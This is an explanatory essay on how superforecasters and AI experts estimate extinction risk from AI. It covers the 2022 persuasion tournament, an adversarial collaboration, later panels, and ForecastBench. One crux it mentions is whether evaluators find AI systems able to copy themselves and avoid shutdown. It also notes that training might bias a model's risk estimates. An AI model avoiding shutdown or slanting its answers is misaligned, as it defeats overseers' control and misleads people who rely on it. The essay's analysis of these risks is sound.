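Superforecasters, people with good forecasting records, disagree with AI experts about the risk of extinction from AI, so a funder has no shared figure to use. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and paid them to persuade each other. After four months, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

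### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the two numbers must have been swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI catastrophe. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialised in AI.

Over four stages, participants forecast a long list of questions, wrote down their reasons, and revised both in teams. These were the median answers on AI:

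| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Part of the gap may therefore come from how dangerous people think the world is in general, rather than from what the experts know about AI.

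The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts dropped out more often (51% against 19%). One reader suggested that spending a summer on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for a scientist, so the scientists who stayed were probably unusually open to strange ideas.

The groups agreed more about how to divide resources than about probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters' answer fits their forecasts, because they still thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war, which they gave a 0.074% chance of doing so. But in the survey after the tournament, they put nuclear war first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent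 nothing on any of these risks. A funder who has already decided to spend her next grant on preventing human extinction would still get similar advice from both groups, but one choosing between AI and malaria would not, because her choice depends on the size of the risk.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Forecasters can't be rewarded now for being right about 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 the institute used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on how accurate those predictions were. The hope is that people who predict others' forecasts well also forecast events well. Hadshar mentions evidence that this is true for short-run questions, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades.

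People with high scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts.

This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right. The superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they would know what other members think even if they had no special insight into AI. A participant who found a new and convincing argument for a 30% risk would also score no better for it until others were convinced.

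### Why so few people changed their minds

The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when it will be decades before any result could embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

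That fits their explanation, but also a simpler one. Someone who sincerely thinks AI will be fairly safe until it surpasses people, and very dangerous afterwards, would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The sceptics' long-run forecasts were also just as unlikely to be proved wrong any time soon.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, and often waited over a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own argument. A single forecast about pandemics had taken him an hour and a half. Another kept wanting to set up a call, because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread. If their experiences were typical, the tournament shows that this kind of discussion doesn't settle the question, but a better kind of discussion might.

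### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tried a better kind of discussion in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and had them read, write and talk by video for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

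The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion explained little of even this change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

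The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so we can't draw conclusions about experts in general from the size of the gap. But the project helps to show where the disagreement comes from. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. Both also thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%.

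The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. The gap of more than 150-fold between their estimates nearly disappeared when the question had a later deadline and a longer list of bad outcomes. The institute changed both at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

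The two groups reached these figures from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous. A funder who defers to either group's forecast also accepts its choice of comparison and its standard of evidence.

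Participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find AI systems with abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For the middle pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

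The institute describes a fairly informative question for a sceptic whose estimate starts at 1%. She thinks an alarming event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.4%. Even after more than tripling, her estimate would still be far below the other group's. The funder therefore shouldn't expect the next few years to settle the argument, even if they bring real surprises.

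Another strong crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because a peer's change of mind would signal new information. Responding to that signal is reasonable for one person, but if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a group may react to the evidence much too slowly.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose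 average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants, though, failed to beat either a rule that assumes nothing will change or one that assumes the current trend will continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

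The institute also found that participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views about the long-run risks, whether from AI or anything else. A funder would therefore have learned almost nothing by picking out the most accurate participants and adopting their figure for AI extinction.

Short-run skill may still matter for long-run forecasting, because with only 38 questions, luck affects scores enough to hide weak correlations. But the people who hoped short-run records would settle the dispute needed a clear pattern, and none has appeared so far. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

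### What four surprises about AI are worth

The experts did have an advantage on AI itself. The institute lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
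|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio, so Olympiad gold alone multiplies the odds that the experts understand AI progress better by 3.7. If the four results were independent, one could multiply all the ratios:

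2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

(The exact product of the unrounded ratios is 64.7.) Someone who started with no preference between the groups would then be over 98% sure that the experts had the better picture.

But the four results are far from independent, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Someone who had learned in 2022 that this improvement was coming would have expected high scores on all four. In the extreme case, they are one result that the institute measured four times, and should count only once. The typical ratio (the geometric mean) is 2.8, so the evidence would then favour the experts by only about 3 to 1, and someone who started at even odds would be about 74% sure.

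The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the results were correlated at 0.5, the formula for the effective number of experts would make them worth about 1.6 independent results. Raising 2.8 to the power of 1.6 gives odds of about 5 to 1. This is only a rough use of the formula, but 5 to 1 is much more sensible than 65 to 1.

Even 5 to 1 may be too favorable to the experts. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study. If so,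 the AI experts were right partly because they happened to study a technology that advanced quickly.

All this evidence is about who foresaw AI's abilities, not its dangers. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also expected powerful AI this century, but that expectation hardly affected their estimate of the risk.

### Putting the two groups together

The funder could still combine the two medians. Averaging them in log-odds, with equal weight on each group, gives

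½ × ln(0.03/0.97) + ½ × ln(0.0038/0.9962) = ½ × (−3.48) + ½ × (−5.57) = −4.52

which is a probability of about 1.1%. If she gives the experts 80% of the weight because they did better on AI, she gets −3.89, or about 2.0%. An 80% weight corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, within the range of what the four AI results might justify, though nothing forces her to turn odds about who is right into weights in an average.

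The range from 1.1% to 2.0% is narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about how much weight each group deserves. It isn't a range that probably contains the right answer. Both groups could be wrong in the same direction, and the medians don't show the wide disagreement within each group.

It also covers only extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that getting the population below 5,000 would be hard, since even a nuclear war or the worst pandemic might not reach every remote island. (Scott Alexander, who wrote it, had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.) For the death of a tenth of humanity, the same two weightings of the tournament's medians give 5% and 9%. The funder also counts a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, which neither question covers. So the tournament doesn't show that her 15% is too high, but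 she can't cite these two groups to defend 15% as an estimate of extinction alone.

The way the institute asked for estimates may also matter. The institute ran the experiment in which members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower when asked for odds. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A commenter replied that the smaller effect could still be a thousand-fold one.

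Another commenter noticed that several forecasters who had stood out in Alexander's yearly contests, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that his own high estimate might have made him notice the pattern. Still, the funder shouldn't treat 0.38% as the view of good forecasters in general.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

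Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters expected the best score on the MATH test to be about 13% by mid-2022. The actual figure was about 50%. That result came out during the tournament, and participants still underestimated later progress on the same test.

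Forecasters did better at predicting AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the predictions that 421 people made in a survey around the start of that year. Their median forecasts were mostly close on five benchmarks related to AI research. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

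They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached about $30 billion. Only 58% of the 80% confidence ranges that individuals gave for revenue contained the actual figure. They expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

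Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are too few to conclude much. The 30% forecast is the most informative, because forecasters had doubted that models could give beginners much help with such weapons.

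These respondents were far more worried about AI than the superforecasters of 2022 were. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their accuracy on the benchmarks is little evidence that this worry is justified, because people with quite different views of the future can extrapolate the same trend. When Epoch AI compared respondents who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, the two groups did about equally well on the benchmarks.

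The institute's own panel, LEAP, gives a more recent picture, from experts recruited across several professions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial AI system that can outdo a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

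The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. An expert with these figures gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Her overall probability is therefore 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, by 2065, and it passes 50% in the late 2050s.

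The superforecasters are no longer the sceptics on this question. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their answers to the institute about how much AI would matter by 2040 shifted about twice as far as the experts' did. They also expect AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

The change in timelines gives a way to test how much of the old disagreement was about *when* AGI would come. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered then raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Nobody can consistently hold the superforecasters' two figures and also think AGI by 2070 very likely, because

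P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if AGI by 2070)

so the chance of AGI by 2070 can't be more than 0.225/1, or about 22%. (The definitions of extinction differed slightly, so this is approximate.)

In 2026 the median superforecaster's answers implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, although under a different definition of AGI. Someone who combined this timeline with the 2022 superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction conditional on AGI would put the overall chance of extinction at at least 0.4%, and it could be close to 1% if they were nearly sure of AGI by 2070. Shorter timelines should therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate, but not to the experts' level. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what happens once AGI exists, as the adversarial collaboration also found.

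### When panellists expect too little

LEAP's members tend to underestimate how fast AI will improve on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven points, and an easier set could account for some of the jump.

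The 2026 survey has a similar example. METR measures the longest software tasks an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

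The funder should therefore be suspicious of panel forecasts that imply a sudden slowdown on a benchmark that has been rising quickly. Extending the trend is a reasonable check because that rule did well in the tournament. Correcting the AGI dates is harder. If experts underestimate test scores, their dates may be too late, but they may also be right that high test scores won't quickly lead to systems that can replace a professional.

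The experts' estimates of the risk depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's members considered two scenarios for 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The median expert gave a 2% chance after slow progress, and a 10% chance after rapid progress, that AI would kill over 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100.

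Suppose the funder accepts both figures. If she thinks the two versions are equally likely and ignores anything in between, her estimate is 6%. If she thinks the experts have underestimated the speed and gives the rapid version a 75% chance, her estimate is 8%. In the second case, she defers to the panel on how dangerous each kind of world is, but uses her own judgement and the panel's record of underestimating benchmarks to decide how likely each world is.

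Even the panel's rapid-progress figure is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. One might have expected a higher figure in 2026, when AI was much more advanced. The most likely explanation is that the panels differ, since LEAP includes economists and people from industry, and the 2022 experts had unusually close ties to effective altruism.

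The superforecasters disagreed with the AI specialists about extinction, but they didn't think AI was harmless. They gave smaller disasters a higher probability than the specialists did, with a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with the specialists' 62%.

### Whether to defer to AI systems

The funder might consider asking an AI system instead. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human superforecasters on questions about real events. In July 2026 it announced that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were close enough to the superforecasters that chance could explain the difference. Cassi AI's system, which ranked highest of these, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language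 models.

ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. These suit a machine that can quickly look up how often things happen. Its other questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these too, which is more impressive because they require more judgement.

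The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. "Statistically level" means only that the institute couldn't rule out equal accuracy. The p-value for the Google DeepMind system was 0.14, so if the system were as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least that large in the same direction would turn up about one time in seven. A real gap might become clear with more questions.

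The comparison also depends on questions that resolve quickly. A system can appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. The results are good evidence for deferring to such a system about next month's inflation figures, or at least for giving it as much weight as a superforecaster, but they aren't evidence about how well it can forecast events in 2100. Among the tournament's human participants, accuracy on short-run questions had no visible connection with any particular view of AI risk, and there is no better evidence of such a connection for machines.

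An AI system's estimate of AI risk is also unlikely to be independent of the estimates the funder already has. The system learned from human writing, including the tournament's results, the AI Impacts surveys and years of argument on forums. If it answers 5%, it may be repeating a survey result. If the system's typical error is 1 in log-odds, and the funder already has the average estimate of five specialists, with a typical error of 0.77, then by the weight formula the system's answer adds nothing once the correlation between the two errors reaches 0.77. Asking five systems that learned from much the same text wouldn't help much either.

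People can also defer to AI systems without noticing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of methods for forecasting AGI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that three language models did most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text. A funder who read the report and then asked one of those models the same question could easily count the two answers as separate opinions.

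An AI system's estimate of AI risk may also be biased by its training, because the companies that train these systems have an interest in how dangerous people think AI is. The bias could go either way, since a company might train a system to play down the risk or to sound cautious. The funder can't see which way the training has pushed the answer, and on a question about 2100 she has no results to check it against.

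So she has no good grounds to defer to an AI system on the size of the risk. She can defer to one more readily on the short-run questions behind her estimate, such as how high a benchmark score will be next year, as long as she tracks its accuracy. It may also help her find an argument she missed, which she can then assess for herself. To test whether its figure for AI catastrophe just repeats what it has been told, she could ask the same question in percentages and in odds, and again after telling it that a famous expert said 50%. If the answer changes a lot each time, it deserves very little weight.
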